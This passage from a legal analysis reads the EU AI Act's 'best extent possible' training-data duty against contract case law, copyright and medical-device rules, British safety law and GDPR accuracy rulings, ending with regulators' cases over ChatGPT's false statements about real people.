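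The same contract also contained promises of result, which the court handled differently. Akorn had stated that it complied with FDA rules, and the court considered, regardless of Akorn's efforts, whether that was true and, if not, how much the difference mattered. According to Skadden's *Court of Chancery Authorizes Termination of Merger Agreement* (2018), the court estimated that the data problems had reduced the company's value by about $900 million, or 21%, which gave Fresenius a separate ground to terminate. Fresenius had promised to take "all actions necessary" for antitrust approval, with no efforts wording. For about a week it pursued a strategy that would have delayed approval, and the court found a breach even though Fresenius soon reversed course. The breach was too small for Fresenius to lose its right to terminate.

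Not all of this transfers to Article 10(3). The judge could look to the FDA's detailed rules to see what an ordinary drug company does, whereas AI developers have no equally settled practice. If most developers check their data poorly, comparing a developer with the ordinary one would excuse poor work, but the Act's reference to the best possible data would not. Data integrity is also narrower than accuracy. A wrong label can have a perfect audit trail if the annotator signed and dated an honest mistake, so the case gives no guidance on how many wrong labels are too many.

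Deal lawyers rank the promise Akorn broke among the weakest efforts clauses, so the same conduct would almost certainly breach a duty to get as close to error-free data as possible. A developer would be in much the same position as Akorn if an audit showed that 3% of its labels were wrong and it froze the relabelling budget until after the launch. A developer that lost data in an accident could be less confident that the excuse for Akorn's lost database would cover it, because a stricter duty may require better backups.

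### Effort measured against a company's own conduct

A contract can measure efforts by the promisor's own behaviour instead of that of a hypothetical reasonable company. Johnson & Johnson accepted such a clause in 2019 when it bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion, plus up to $2.35 billion if the robots reached regulatory and sales milestones. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026), J&J had a rival robot project, and Auris feared that its robots would lose out inside the larger company. J&J therefore promised the efforts it usually devoted to its own "priority medical device products" of similar potential at a similar stage. Both sides understood that only one J&J product fitted this description, an orthopaedic robot called Velys, whose teams had aggressive timelines and cash incentives for quick regulatory clearance.

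J&J made Auris's main robot, iPlatform, compete with the in-house project and then combined the two, rather than giving iPlatform the same treatment. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Supreme Court's Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract* (2026) reports that J&J effectively shelved iPlatform and made none of the milestone payments. The former owners sued and won more than $1 billion after a ten-day trial, according to Arnold & Porter's *Lessons From Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis* (2026).

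On appeal, J&J relied on a list of ten factors that the contract allowed it to consider, including development risk, competition and expected profit. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the trial court's reading that J&J could use these factors to adjust its efforts for a priority device, but could not stop treating the robot as a priority whenever its business interests changed.

J&J won on the first iPlatform milestone, worth $400 million. The contract tied that payment to a simplified form of clearance, which the FDA later stopped offering for this kind of robot. The trial court had implied a duty to seek clearance by a longer route, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling because the parties could have foreseen the change and had already allocated the risk. It upheld the finding that J&J breached the efforts clause for the other iPlatform milestones, and a separate finding of fraud.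 Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the former owners, puts the final judgment at about $811 million.

A company's own conduct is easier to prove than a hypothetical company's, because the evidence is in its budgets and schedules. If a provider has three radiologists check each image for its best-selling detector but only one for a cheaper model, it can hardly argue that three were impossible for the cheaper one. Comparing a company's products does not help when it neglects them all equally, so a contract may also need an outside standard. Article 10(3) does not refer to the provider's usual practice, so under it the comparison would only be evidence of what was possible.

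### AI contracts that copy the Act

Public bodies that buy AI can already write the wording of Article 10(3) into their contracts. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) repeat its data requirements almost word for word, including "to the best extent possible". An earlier version, the European Commission's *Draft EU Clauses* (2023), grew out of standard terms that the City of Amsterdam wrote in 2018 for buying algorithms. The Commission describes the 2025 version as a working document, not its official position. The clauses may still spread beyond the public sector, since IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* calls them an increasingly reliable source of best practice for private AI contracts. Courts may therefore first interpret "to the best extent possible" in a dispute between a city and its software supplier,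 rather than in a case under the Act.

The contractual duty differs from the statutory one in three ways. Under the Act, the provider states the intended purpose, while under the clauses it is the public body's intended use, as described in the contract and the supplier's materials. The contractual duty also continues after delivery, whenever the supplier uses data that may affect the system during the contract. Finally, it covers every data set used in development, including those the buyer provides. According to a drafting note, the data article assumes that the supplier has full access to the data, and the parties need other arrangements if only the buyer holds it. A court applying the UNIDROIT factors would reach a similar result, because a buyer that controls the data influences the supplier's performance.

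The clauses also state that the supplier "ensures" the quality of the data. This verb normally creates an obligation of result, so a buyer might argue that any wrong label is a breach. That argument should fail because it would give the words "to the best extent possible" no effect. As in the Act, those words do not apply to relevance or representativeness, so effort is no defence if the data fails either requirement.

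The largest difference is in enforcement. On request, the supplier must hand over all the information needed to show compliance. The buyer may audit the system once a year and after any substantial modification, and the supplier must pay its own costs if the audit reveals a breach. If the buyer finds a breach, it sets a reasonable deadline for repairs, and a supplier that misses it is automatically in default. The wording carelessly refers to breaches of "this article", which a supplier could read as covering only its duty to cooperate with audits. A court would probably reject that reading, because the audit is meant to assess compliance with all the clauses.

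This procedure makes the duty of effort stricter over time. Before an audit, a supplier may fairly say that it could not have found a particular wrong label. Once the auditor lists 400 wrong labels, correcting them is clearly possible, and a supplier that leaves them in place can no longer claim to have done its best. The clauses separately require a supplier to take immediate corrective action if it has reason to think its system does not conform.

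A court hearing such a dispute would start with the law governing the contract, usually that of the buyer's country. The model clauses are meant for a larger agreement. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, quotes the Commission's warning that the 2023 version is not a full contract and needs tailoring to each purchase. Because the phrase comes from an EU law, the court would probably want to give it the same meaning as in the Act. It could ask the EU's Court of Justice, which has given guidance before on contracts that borrowed terms from EU rules.

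Without such guidance, the court would probably ask which checks were available, which of them a determined supplier would have made at the contract's price, and why this supplier left any of them out. If a city paid €2 million for a system and the supplier never had experts recheck a sample of labels, which would have cost €20,000, that omission would be very hard to defend. If the supplier had a sample rechecked, corrected the errors and still delivered some wrong labels on hairline fractures, it would probably have met its duty.

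The parties can remove much of this uncertainty by defining the required effort in the contract. Huntsman and J&J both lost because their contracts did this. The model clauses have an annex for the accuracy of the finished system but none for the error rate of the data. A buyer could add one that requires, for example, two independent radiologists for each image and a random audit of 4,000 labels before delivery.

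## How courts read effort wording in legislation

Judges interpret effort wording in legislation by looking at the words the legislators chose, the provisions around them and the aim of the law, whereas with a contract they ask what the parties agreed. The Court of Justice of the European Union will be the highest authority on Article 10(3), and national courts can refer questions about the meaning of EU law to it.

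### How EU courts interpret a phrase

In Ekro, a 1984 dispute about export subsidies for beef, the Court of Justice held that a term in EU law has one independent meaning throughout the Union unless the law refers to national law for its definition. Article 10(3) does not refer to national law, so an Irish judge could not simply apply the English cases on best endeavours, and a French judge could not simply apply the French rules on obligations of means. In 2021 guidance, the Commission took the same view of "best efforts" in EU copyright law.

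The EU publishes its laws in 24 official languages, and all versions have equal authority, as the Court said in CILFIT (1982). A provider therefore cannot rely on the English words alone. The table compares three language versions of Article 10(3) with the original Article 4, which required companies to make an effort to teach their staff about AI until legislators rewrote it in 2026.

| Language | Article 10(3) | Original Article 4 |
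|---|---|---|
| English | "to the best extent possible" | "to their best extent" |
| German | "so weit wie möglich" (as far as possible) | "nach besten Kräften" (to the best of their powers) |
| French | "dans toute la mesure du possible" (to the full extent possible) | the same words as in Article 10(3) |

No language version mentions cost. In the German text (European Union, 2024), Article 4 measures effort by the company's own abilities, whereas Article 10(3) refers only to what is possible. A German reader might conclude that a small provider cannot excuse poor data by pointing to its limited means. But the European Union's French text uses the same phrase in both articles, which does not support that distinction. When versions differ, the Court looks to the purpose and general scheme of the law, so the German wording is only weak evidence for this reading.

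The English grammar allows "in view of the intended purpose" to apply only to "complete". The German version puts these words first, before all four criteria, which confirms that the intended purpose also determines what counts as an error.

After the wording, the Court considers the context. Article 9 of the Act requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks as far as "technically feasible". If the legislators had wanted technology to be the only limit on the data duty, they could have used the same words in Article 10(3). They wrote "possible" instead, which suggests that other limits count too, though legislators are not always so consistent. Article 15, which requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, does not define the phrase either.

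The Act's purpose supports both sides, since Article 1 names both a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights and support for innovation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on rules for general-purpose AI, follows the same steps of wording, context and purpose, then adds two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile*. *Effet utile* favours readings that give a provision practical effect, so it counts against any reading under which a token check of the data would be enough.

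Proportionality limits how much a best-efforts duty can require. A burden must be suitable and necessary for its aim, and its disadvantages must not be out of proportion to that aim. If several measures would work equally well, the law may require only the least burdensome. A provider that can find the same wrong labels with a €5,000 check or a €50,000 check therefore has a strong argument that the cheaper one is enough. The principle helps the provider less when the more expensive check finds more errors, as it usually does.

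### "Best efforts" in the Copyright Directive

The closest EU precedent is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022). It concerned Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive, which makes large content-sharing platforms liable when their users upload protected works without permission. A platform avoids liability only if it can show that it made best efforts to obtain a licence and best efforts, by "high industry standards of professional diligence", to keep out the specific works that rights holders have identified. It must also show that it removed works promptly after a proper notice and made best efforts to prevent new uploads of them.

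Unlike the AI Act, the directive explains how to measure the effort. Under Article 17(5), courts must apply the principle of proportionality and consider, among other things:

- the type, audience and size of the service, and the type of works that users upload
- the availability of suitable and effective tools, and their cost to the platform

Under Recital 66, a court should also ask whether the platform has taken all the steps that "a diligent operator" would take to achieve the result, considering best industry practice, the effectiveness of the steps and the evolving state of the art. Platforms with a turnover below €10 million need not filter uploads during their first three years in the EU, but they must still seek licences and remove works after a notice. If they pass five million monthly visitors, they must also try to keep removed works from reappearing.

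Poland asked the Court to annul these rules. It argued that platforms could avoid liability only by scanning every upload automatically, which would block lawful posts and violate freedom of expression. The Court agreed that the rules restrict that freedom, but it found that they include enough safeguards and dismissed the action in April 2022.

The directive does not list the measures a platform must take, and Poland objected to this vagueness. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted the open wording because it can adapt to different companies and to new technology. The Court added that letting companies choose the measures that best suit their resources and abilities may even be necessary to protect their freedom to conduct a business. An AI provider could similarly argue that Article 10(3) lets it choose its own data quality checks.

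This freedom can be small in practice. The Court found that platforms that receive very many uploads had to use automatic recognition tools, because nobody at the hearing could name an alternative. A duty to make best efforts may therefore require a particular tool even though the law never mentions it. A provider with ten million training images could hardly do its best without some automatic search for duplicates and suspect labels, because people cannot check every image.

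Article 17(7) states that cooperation between platforms and rights holders must not make lawful uploads unavailable. The Court held that this provision "prescribes a specific result", whereas the filtering duty in the same article requires only best efforts. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *CJEU upholds Article 17* (2022), the Commission had based its defence of the rules on this hierarchy, which representatives of rights holders and three member states led by France had disputed.

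Article 10(3) combines duties of effort and duties of result in one sentence, and a similar hierarchy would make sense there. A provider might delete every X-ray on which its radiologists disagree, which would reduce the number of wrong labels. But if most of the deleted images show elderly patients with hairline fractures, the remaining data may no longer be sufficiently representative. Under the Court's reasoning, effort towards one aim does not excuse failing to achieve a result that the law requires, so the provider would have to find another way to correct its labels.

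The copyright case is an imperfect guide because the Court decided only whether the rules were valid, not how much any particular platform had to spend. It also based some limits on freedom of expression, including the rule that platforms need not assess for themselves whether disputed content is lawful. A company that sells a fracture detector cannot claim a similar exemption from difficult medical judgements, because it is offering to make them.

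Cost is probably still relevant under Article 10(3) of the AI Act, even though Article 17(5) of the directive mentions cost and Article 10(3) does not. The stronger argument is that proportionality applies to all EU law, so Article 17(5) only spells out what courts would have considered anyway. The Court told national authorities to respect proportionality as a general principle when they apply the directive. It also said that EU laws should, if possible, be read consistently with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects the freedom to conduct a business. The opposing argument is that legislators list cost when they want it to count, so leaving it out of Article 10(3) excludes it. The omission may still reduce the weight courts give to cost.

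### The Munich TikTok case

German courts have since considered the duty to seek licences in a dispute between TikTok and Nikita Ventures, a company that licenses films to online platforms. Users had posted material from ten short films on TikTok. Nikita Ventures offered TikTok a licence in January 2022, and months of talks followed without a result.

Braun (2024), in *Munich District Court rules on TikTok’s duty to negotiate licences seriously*, describes the first decision, in which the regional court ruled on 9 February 2024 that TikTok had not made its best efforts. Both sides had to negotiate fairly and quickly, exchange the necessary information and answer questions without delay. Nikita Ventures had supplied information when asked, but TikTok had not suggested a price. The court concluded that TikTok did not want a prompt agreement that served both sides. It also held that a platform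 has to meet all the conditions for exemption, so blocking the films could not make up for inadequate licence talks.

The Munich Higher Regional Court, or OLG München (2026), reversed this decision on 29 January 2026 and dismissed the claim. It agreed that a platform cannot choose between seeking licences and blocking works, and that best efforts can require negotiating in good faith, not only accepting a finished offer. But proportionality limits the duty. Under the German statute that implements the directive, a platform may wait for most rights holders to come forward instead of searching for them. Those rights holders must also offer a substantial catalogue on reasonable terms.

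The higher court decided the case on a further condition. A platform has to negotiate only with someone who can actually grant the rights, because negotiations take time and money. The duty normally begins when the other side has explained and documented its rights well enough for the platform to check them. In February 2022, Nikita Ventures had merely written that it held exclusive worldwide rights. That was false, since its own licence did not cover the ten films until 10 May. It did not supply adequate proof later, even when TikTok asked for it, and the contracts it relied on in court did not show that it could license the films to TikTok.

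The judgment therefore describes the effort standard but does not apply it to TikTok's behaviour in the talks. The court never decided whether months without a price offer would have met the standard if Nikita Ventures had proved its rights. Its general remarks on fair, prompt and open negotiation resemble the regional court's. It refused leave to appeal, partly because the outcome did not depend on unsettled questions of principle, and noted that Germany's highest civil court had not yet ruled on the statute. The case does not show that TikTok did enough, and the regional court's finding that it did too little no longer stands.

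The court also rejected the complaint that TikTok had removed videos too slowly. Nikita Ventures' lawyers emailed a list of links on 29 July 2022, and TikTok blocked them 13 days later. The court considered this prompt enough because the email did not clearly request removal and bypassed TikTok's reporting system.

Only some of this applies to training data. A provider's duty under Article 10(3) does not depend on a request, so the provider cannot wait for a patient to prove that a label is wrong. But the court's use of proportionality may matter when outsiders report errors. If a hospital writes that "some labels look odd", the provider could reasonably ask for examples before rechecking 100,000 images. It would have no such excuse if it received a precise list of wrong labels, as with an auditor's list under the model contract clauses.

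### A limit written into medical device law

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, which covers products such as the fracture detector, uses a phrase almost identical to the German version of Article 10(3). Annex I requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible" and defines this to mean as far as possible without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio, which compares the good a device does with the harm it may cause.

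The maker of a fracture detector, for example, can make the software more sensitive, so that it reports a possible fracture at the slightest sign. The software will then miss fewer broken wrists but flag more healthy ones, and patients without fractures may get needless scans or casts. The maker must keep reducing the risk of missed fractures until any further reduction would do patients more harm than good.

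The EU medical device regulation's definition of reducing risks "as far as possible" does not mention cost. The directives that the regulation replaced used the same phrase, and an annex to the 2012 European edition of the risk management standard for medical devices interpreted it as ruling out economic considerations. The older international standard had allowed manufacturers to stop reducing risks once they were as low as reasonably practicable, a test that can include cost. Medical device law is therefore the best EU support for a strict reading of "possible".

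Applied to data, the same limit would require a provider to remove errors until further cleaning made the system worse. Deleting odd-looking but genuine fractures would go beyond that point, while paying a third radiologist to review disputed labels usually would not. But legislators defined the limit in the Medical Devices Regulation and not in the AI Act, although the two laws overlap. A court could conclude that they wanted the two laws read consistently, or that they deliberately left the limit open in the AI Act. Errors in data also differ from risks to patients, since most wrong labels do no direct harm but a few can do a lot.

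### Gross disproportion in British safety law

British workplace safety law has long used qualified duties, and judges have explained how to weigh a risk against the burden of preventing it. In Edwards v National Coal Board (Court of Appeal, 1949), a miner had died when part of an underground road collapsed. The law required the mine's operator to make such roads secure unless this was not reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith explained that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". A court must compare the risk with the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The operator may omit a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

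The test differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which can be shown with a simple formula. Let *C* be the cost of a precaution, *B* the value of the harm it would prevent, and *k* a number greater than 1 that expresses how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. The operator may omit the precaution only if

*C* > *k* × *B*

Suppose an expert review of labels would cost €50,000 and prevent expected harm worth €20,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which *k* is 1, would advise against it. If a court set *k* at 3, the provider would have to spend up to three times the expected harm, or €60,000, so it could not skip the review. The judges in Edwards did not fix a number, so the formula shows only that the test favours precautions, not by how much.

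Edwards also requires the operator to prove the disproportion, and the Coal Board lost because it had not done so. The operator must make the comparison from the position before the accident. By analogy, a provider that had not considered the risk before release could not justify a missing check by working out, after a patient's injury, that the check would have been expensive.

In Commission v United Kingdom (C-127/05), the European Commission challenged a British law that required employers to ensure workers' safety only "so far as is reasonably practicable". An EU directive requires employers to "ensure" the safety of workers in every aspect related to their work, and the Commission argued that the British wording let employers escape responsibility by pointing to cost. The Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2007. It held that the directive does not make employers liable regardless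 of fault, and that the Commission had not proved that the British wording fell short of the directive.

The ruling gives limited support to a gross disproportion test under the AI Act. The Court tolerated the British qualifier even though the EU law had none, so it should have little difficulty with a similar limit where the EU law itself contains one. But the Commission lost because it failed to prove its case, and the Court did not adopt the gross disproportion test as a rule of EU law. A court interpreting Article 10(3) would be free to choose a different test.

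### Duties of conduct in international law

In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave an advisory opinion on deep-sea mining. It said that a state that sponsors a mining company must ensure that the company follows the rules. The Chamber described this duty as an obligation of conduct, which is the international counterpart of an obligation of means. It requires the state "to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost" to obtain compliance, but not to achieve it in every case.

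According to the Chamber, measures that show sufficient diligence today may no longer be enough once scientific or technical knowledge improves, and riskier activities require more care. The Chamber also rejected a generally lower standard for developing countries, since mining companies might otherwise look for sponsors with lax rules. The same concern could arise with AI if small providers owed less care for their data than large ones, because a large company could then develop its riskiest systems through a small subsidiary.

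The International Court of Justice took a more flexible view of capacity in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It described the duty to prevent significant harm to the climate as one of stringent due diligence, under which states must use all the means at their disposal. The measures required depend partly on a state's capabilities, the science and the risk. A state that takes all the measures in its power does not breach the duty, even if the harm still occurs.

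The climate opinion also deals with wording close to "to the best extent possible". Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own climate targets, which are to reflect its "highest possible ambition". The Court rejected some states' argument that the choice was theirs alone. It held that a state's discretion is limited because its targets must be capable of making an adequate contribution to the agreed temperature goal. On similar reasoning, a provider that decides for itself how many errors are acceptable would have to show that its choice serves the purpose of the data duty.

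These opinions are about states, not companies, and they do not bind national courts that apply the AI Act. They are useful mainly because they reject the idea that a duty of effort is automatically weak.

### From strict to lenient

The cases and statutes support five readings of Article 10(3). They differ on when a provider may stop looking for errors and correcting them.

| Reading | The provider may stop when | Closest legal model |
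|---|---|---|
| Technical limit | no available method would find or correct more errors | The literal wording |
| Benefit limit | more cleaning would make the system worse | Medical Devices Regulation |
| Gross disproportion | the next step would cost far more than the harm it would prevent | Edwards |
| Diligent operator | it has taken every step that a diligent provider would take, considering cost and the state of the art | Copyright Directive |
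| Common practice | its data are as good as is usual in the industry | None of the laws above |

The best argument for setting the duty at the technical limit is the text, especially the French version, which refers to the full extent of the possible. But a provider could always hire another radiologist to check each image, and a duty that required this would be very hard to reconcile with proportionality.

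The benefit limit's advantage is a definite end point that comes from EU law and concerns patient safety, not the company's finances. It fits medical AI best because the manufacturer already has to assess benefits and risks. Systems that screen job applicants have no established benefit-risk ratio, so a court would have to invent one and explain why the legislators left out the definition they had used in 2017.

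A gross disproportion test would give real force to the word "best" and still let a provider refuse absurdly expensive measures. It would also adjust to the stakes. A €50,000 check might be unnecessary for software that sorts letters from CVs but necessary for software that looks for fractures. The main objection is that the test comes from British case law. Britain is no longer an EU member, so the test would need another basis in EU law, most plausibly the principle of proportionality.

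The diligent operator reading rests on the closest comparison, Article 17 of the Copyright Directive, in which the same legislature used similar words and explained them. The reading resembles the "all reasonable steps" standard that courts apply to best-efforts clauses in contracts, and its explicit factors make it easier for judges to use. A provider's opponent would point out that Article 17 regulates an economic conflict between platforms and rights holders, while the AI Act protects people's health and rights, so a level of effort that is fair to film studios may be too low for patients.

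The best argument for the common practice reading is predictability. A company that risks a fine should be able to know in advance what the law requires, and its industry's usual practice is easier to find out than the best possible practice. But the Court of Justice accepted open wording in the copyright case, and Recital 66 of the copyright directive refers to best industry practice, not average practice. The common practice reading would also excuse any neglect that the whole industry shares, as would the comparison with an ordinary company in Akorn.

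The technical limit and common practice are therefore the least convincing readings. Of the three in between, the diligent operator reading has the most direct support in EU law, and gross disproportion is the best guide to how much weight to give cost within it when people could be seriously hurt. The choice matters most for small companies with dangerous products. Under the copyright factors, a start-up with five employees could argue that an expensive review of its X-ray labels is too much for its size. Under a gross disproportion test, whether the review was required would depend mainly on the risk to patients, and a missed fracture is just as harmful when the detector comes from a small company. Article 10(3) does not mention the provider's size, so the start-up would have the weaker argument.

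## Accuracy duties that are already enforced

Article 10(3) of the AI Act has no case law yet, but European and American authorities already enforce other duties to keep data accurate. The American law on credit reports has required "maximum possible accuracy" since the 1970s, and European data protection law covers almost every organisation that holds personal data. Both laws mainly protect people whose own records are wrong, whereas the AI Act protects people a trained system makes mistakes about. But both define their data duties in terms of effort, and courts have had to decide how much checking that requires and who must prove that it was good enough.

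### Accuracy under the GDPR

The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, binds the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data. A company that trains a fracture detector on X-rays of identifiable patients is normally a controller, so the GDPR and Article 10(3) can apply to the same images and labels.

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". It also requires the controller to take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify without delay any data that are inaccurate for the purposes of the processing. On its own, the first requirement looks like an obligation of result, which a hospital would breach whenever a patient gave a wrong birth date. The second looks like an obligation of means. It seems sensible to read them together, so that a controller is in breach if it omits a reasonable step that would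 have prevented or corrected the error. But this reading is not explicit in the text, and an authority could treat the inaccuracy itself as a breach. Either way, the word "every" makes the required effort demanding. As with best endeavours in English contracts, the controller cannot pick one sensible check and skip the others.

In Deldits (2025), the Court of Justice (CJEU) held that whether data are accurate and complete depends on the purpose for which they were collected, according to its press release *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025). VP, an Iranian refugee, had obtained asylum in Hungary in 2014 on the basis of their transgender identity. Medical certificates stated that VP was born female and identified as male, but the asylum register listed VP as female. In 2022 the authority refused to correct the entry because VP had not proved they had had surgery. According to the CJEU,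 if the register was meant to identify VP, the entry should reflect the gender in which VP lived, not the one assigned at birth.

The Court had used the same reasoning in Nowak (2017), which concerned a trainee accountant's exam script. The script was meant to record what the candidate knew, so his wrong answers were not inaccurate data and he had no right to correct them. The same answers would be errors in a data set meant to teach software accounting rules.

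The purpose itself can be disputed. In a later Hungarian case, the court treated the birth registry as the only lawful source for data on sex. EU Law Analysis (2026) criticised the ruling as in tension with Deldits and argued that identification databases can record current gender while the birth registry keeps the sex recorded at birth. The AI Act reduces this problem because the provider must state the intended purpose in its documents, and those documents can be used against it.

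Under Deldits, a person who wants a correction may also have to supply "relevant and sufficient evidence that may reasonably be required", according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' summary, *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025). The authority could not insist on proof of surgery, and a medical certificate could be enough. A company that receives a complaint about a wrong label can therefore ask for the patient's medical report, but it cannot set conditions that make correction practically impossible.

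The GDPR is stricter than Article 10(3) in one respect, because it gives each person a right to have their own record corrected. If one patient among 100,000 is recorded with the wrong diagnosis, the error hardly affects the detector and the provider may well have met the AI Act's data duty, but the patient can still demand a correction.

### Who must prove that the effort was enough

In July 2019 the Bulgarian media revealed that hackers had broken into the national revenue agency's computers and published personal data. The breach affected more than six million people. One of them claimed 1,000 leva, about €510, because she feared that someone might misuse her data. The case depended on the GDPR's requirement of "appropriate" security measures, which the CJEU interpreted in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023).

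The Court held that the hack did not by itself prove that the agency's measures were inadequate. The GDPR requires controllers to manage the risk of a breach, not eliminate it. It also lets them show that their measures were appropriate, which would make no sense if they had to prevent every breach.

But the agency had to prove that its measures were appropriate. The Court relied partly on Article 5(2), the accountability principle, which requires a controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the principles in Article 5(1). It added that the right to compensation would lose much of its effectiveness if the people affected had to prove that the measures were not appropriate.

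The Court also said that national judges must first identify the risks, including how likely and how serious they are, and then ask whether the measures suited those risks, given the state of the art and the cost. Judges must examine what the measures were, how staff applied them and what effect they had in practice, not only how the controller intended to comply. The data plan that Akorn drew up to show the FDA would fail this test. Judges do not always need an expert's report, and they cannot treat one as automatically sufficient.

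Much of this also applies to accuracy, most clearly the burden of proof, because accuracy is one of the principles in Article 5(1). Combined with Deldits, this means that the person concerned shows that the record is wrong, and the controller then shows what it did to prevent or correct the mistake.

A successful hack does not by itself prove that the controller broke the security rules, but it is less certain that the same holds for a wrong record. The Court relied on the wording of the security rules, which refer to a level of security "appropriate to the risk" and list cost among the factors. Article 5(1)(d) has no such language and begins by simply requiring that data be accurate. The Court's other argument does apply to wrong records, since a controller would gain nothing from proving that it took every reasonable step if any error were already a breach.

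The Court described the security duty as requiring measures to avoid breaches "in so far as it is at all possible", even though the GDPR expressly lets controllers consider the cost of security. The Court therefore treated a duty to do what is possible as compatible with a limit on spending. This is evidence against the strictest reading of Article 10(3) of the AI Act, but only modest evidence, because the judges were summarising the GDPR and not interpreting the word "possible" in the AI Act.

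The agency could not escape liability merely because criminals had caused the harm. A controller is exempt only if it proves no causal link between its own possible breach and the damage. If an attacker plants false images in a provider's collection, a court could similarly ask whether the provider's neglect let the attacker in.

Article 10 of the AI Act has no equivalent of Article 5(2) of the GDPR, although other parts of the Act require providers to keep documentation. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) uses the GDPR's accountability practices as a reference for checking compliance with the Act, so the records kept under the two laws may become similar. Where training data are personal data, the GDPR already requires the controller to be able to prove its efforts.

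### Language models that invent facts about people

Regulators first applied the accuracy principle to a large language model in 2023. On 30 March the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, partly because ChatGPT's answers about them were not always true. In April it agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met certain conditions, including offering people a tool to correct false information about them or, if correction was not technically possible at the time, to have their data erased.

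Under this condition, a company that cannot provide the best remedy must use the next best one, which differs from a simple reading of "to the best extent possible". A developer that cannot establish the correct label for an X-ray might similarly have to remove the image or mark the label as doubtful. OpenAI replied that it was still researching correction and that people could meanwhile send requests by email or through an online form.

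The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national authorities coordinate their work, set up a taskforce on ChatGPT that April. The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) accepted that OpenAI processes data to train a model and not necessarily to provide accurate information. But because users are likely to take the answers as true, including answers about people, the taskforce concluded that OpenAI has to explain that the system produces text by probability and has limited reliability. Such warnings help, but they are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to the taskforce, quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). The taskforce also rejected technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the GDPR. The report's views are preliminary and do not bind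 the national authorities, according to PYMNTS's *European Data Protection Authorities to Investigate OpenAI's ChatGPT*.

The taskforce considered how people foreseeably use the product as well as its purpose, which limits how far a company can lower its own standard. If purpose alone decided the matter, a developer could declare that its product exists only to produce plausible text, and none of its statements would count as inaccurate. Under the AI Act, a provider that describes its fracture detector as "for information only" might meet the same objection if its sales material shows doctors relying on it.

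OpenAI told the Garante that it had warned users since launch that ChatGPT was not an accurate source of information. It also said that it removed unreliable material before training, taught its models to refuse requests for private information, and let people report mistakes. It argued that a fully accurate language model was technically impossible, and cited a November 2023 study in which its models invented facts less often than those of its main competitors.

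The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) did not decide whether these measures were enough. The authority called the legal question far from resolved and described OpenAI's measures as still under way. It classified the alleged breach as continuing. By then OpenAI had an Irish subsidiary, and the GDPR gives the lead in cross-border cases to the authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment. The Garante therefore sent the accuracy file to Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

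The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for breaches concerning a data leak, the legal basis for training, information for users, age checks and a publicity campaign the regulator had ordered. *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) also lists accuracy, but the Garante's own list does not.

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision, including the fine, because the Irish authority had become the lead authority on 15 February 2024, before the Garante adopted the decision. The Garante had argued that it could still punish breaches that were complete by that date. The court found no legal basis for separating complete breaches from continuing ones, and held that the whole case should have gone to Ireland. It examined only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal (PPC Land, 2026). The court therefore did not clear OpenAI or rule on accuracy,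 an issue the Garante had already passed on to Ireland.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has brought complaints about individual errors. In 2024 it objected that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a person. OpenAI replied that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*.

The second complaint concerned a far more serious falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder a third, and was serving 21 years in prison (Fortune, 2025). None of it had happened. But the answer contained his full name and details that resembled his real life, according to Jansen in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*. Jansen argues that an invented statement is personal data if it appears factual, but may not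 be if it is recognisably fiction. In its complaint, noyb (2025) accuses OpenAI of breaching Article 5(1)(d). The group wants the company to delete the output and adjust the model to stop it producing such results.

Holmen's case has also moved to Ireland, and noyb's case page still listed it as pending 20 months after filing. In September 2026, the Irish Data Protection Commission published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report on its supervision of AI. The report's sections on AI technologies cover transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none is devoted to accuracy. No European authority has yet ruled on what "every reasonable step" requires of a language model developer.

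Such a ruling might not clarify Article 10(3) much, because the complaint is about a system's output and Article 10(3) regulates the data that go into it. A model trained on entirely accurate newspaper articles can still combine a real name with somebody else's crime. The rulings on credit reports are more relevant to Article 10(3) because they concern how a company collects and combines records.

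### "Maximum possible accuracy" in American credit reports

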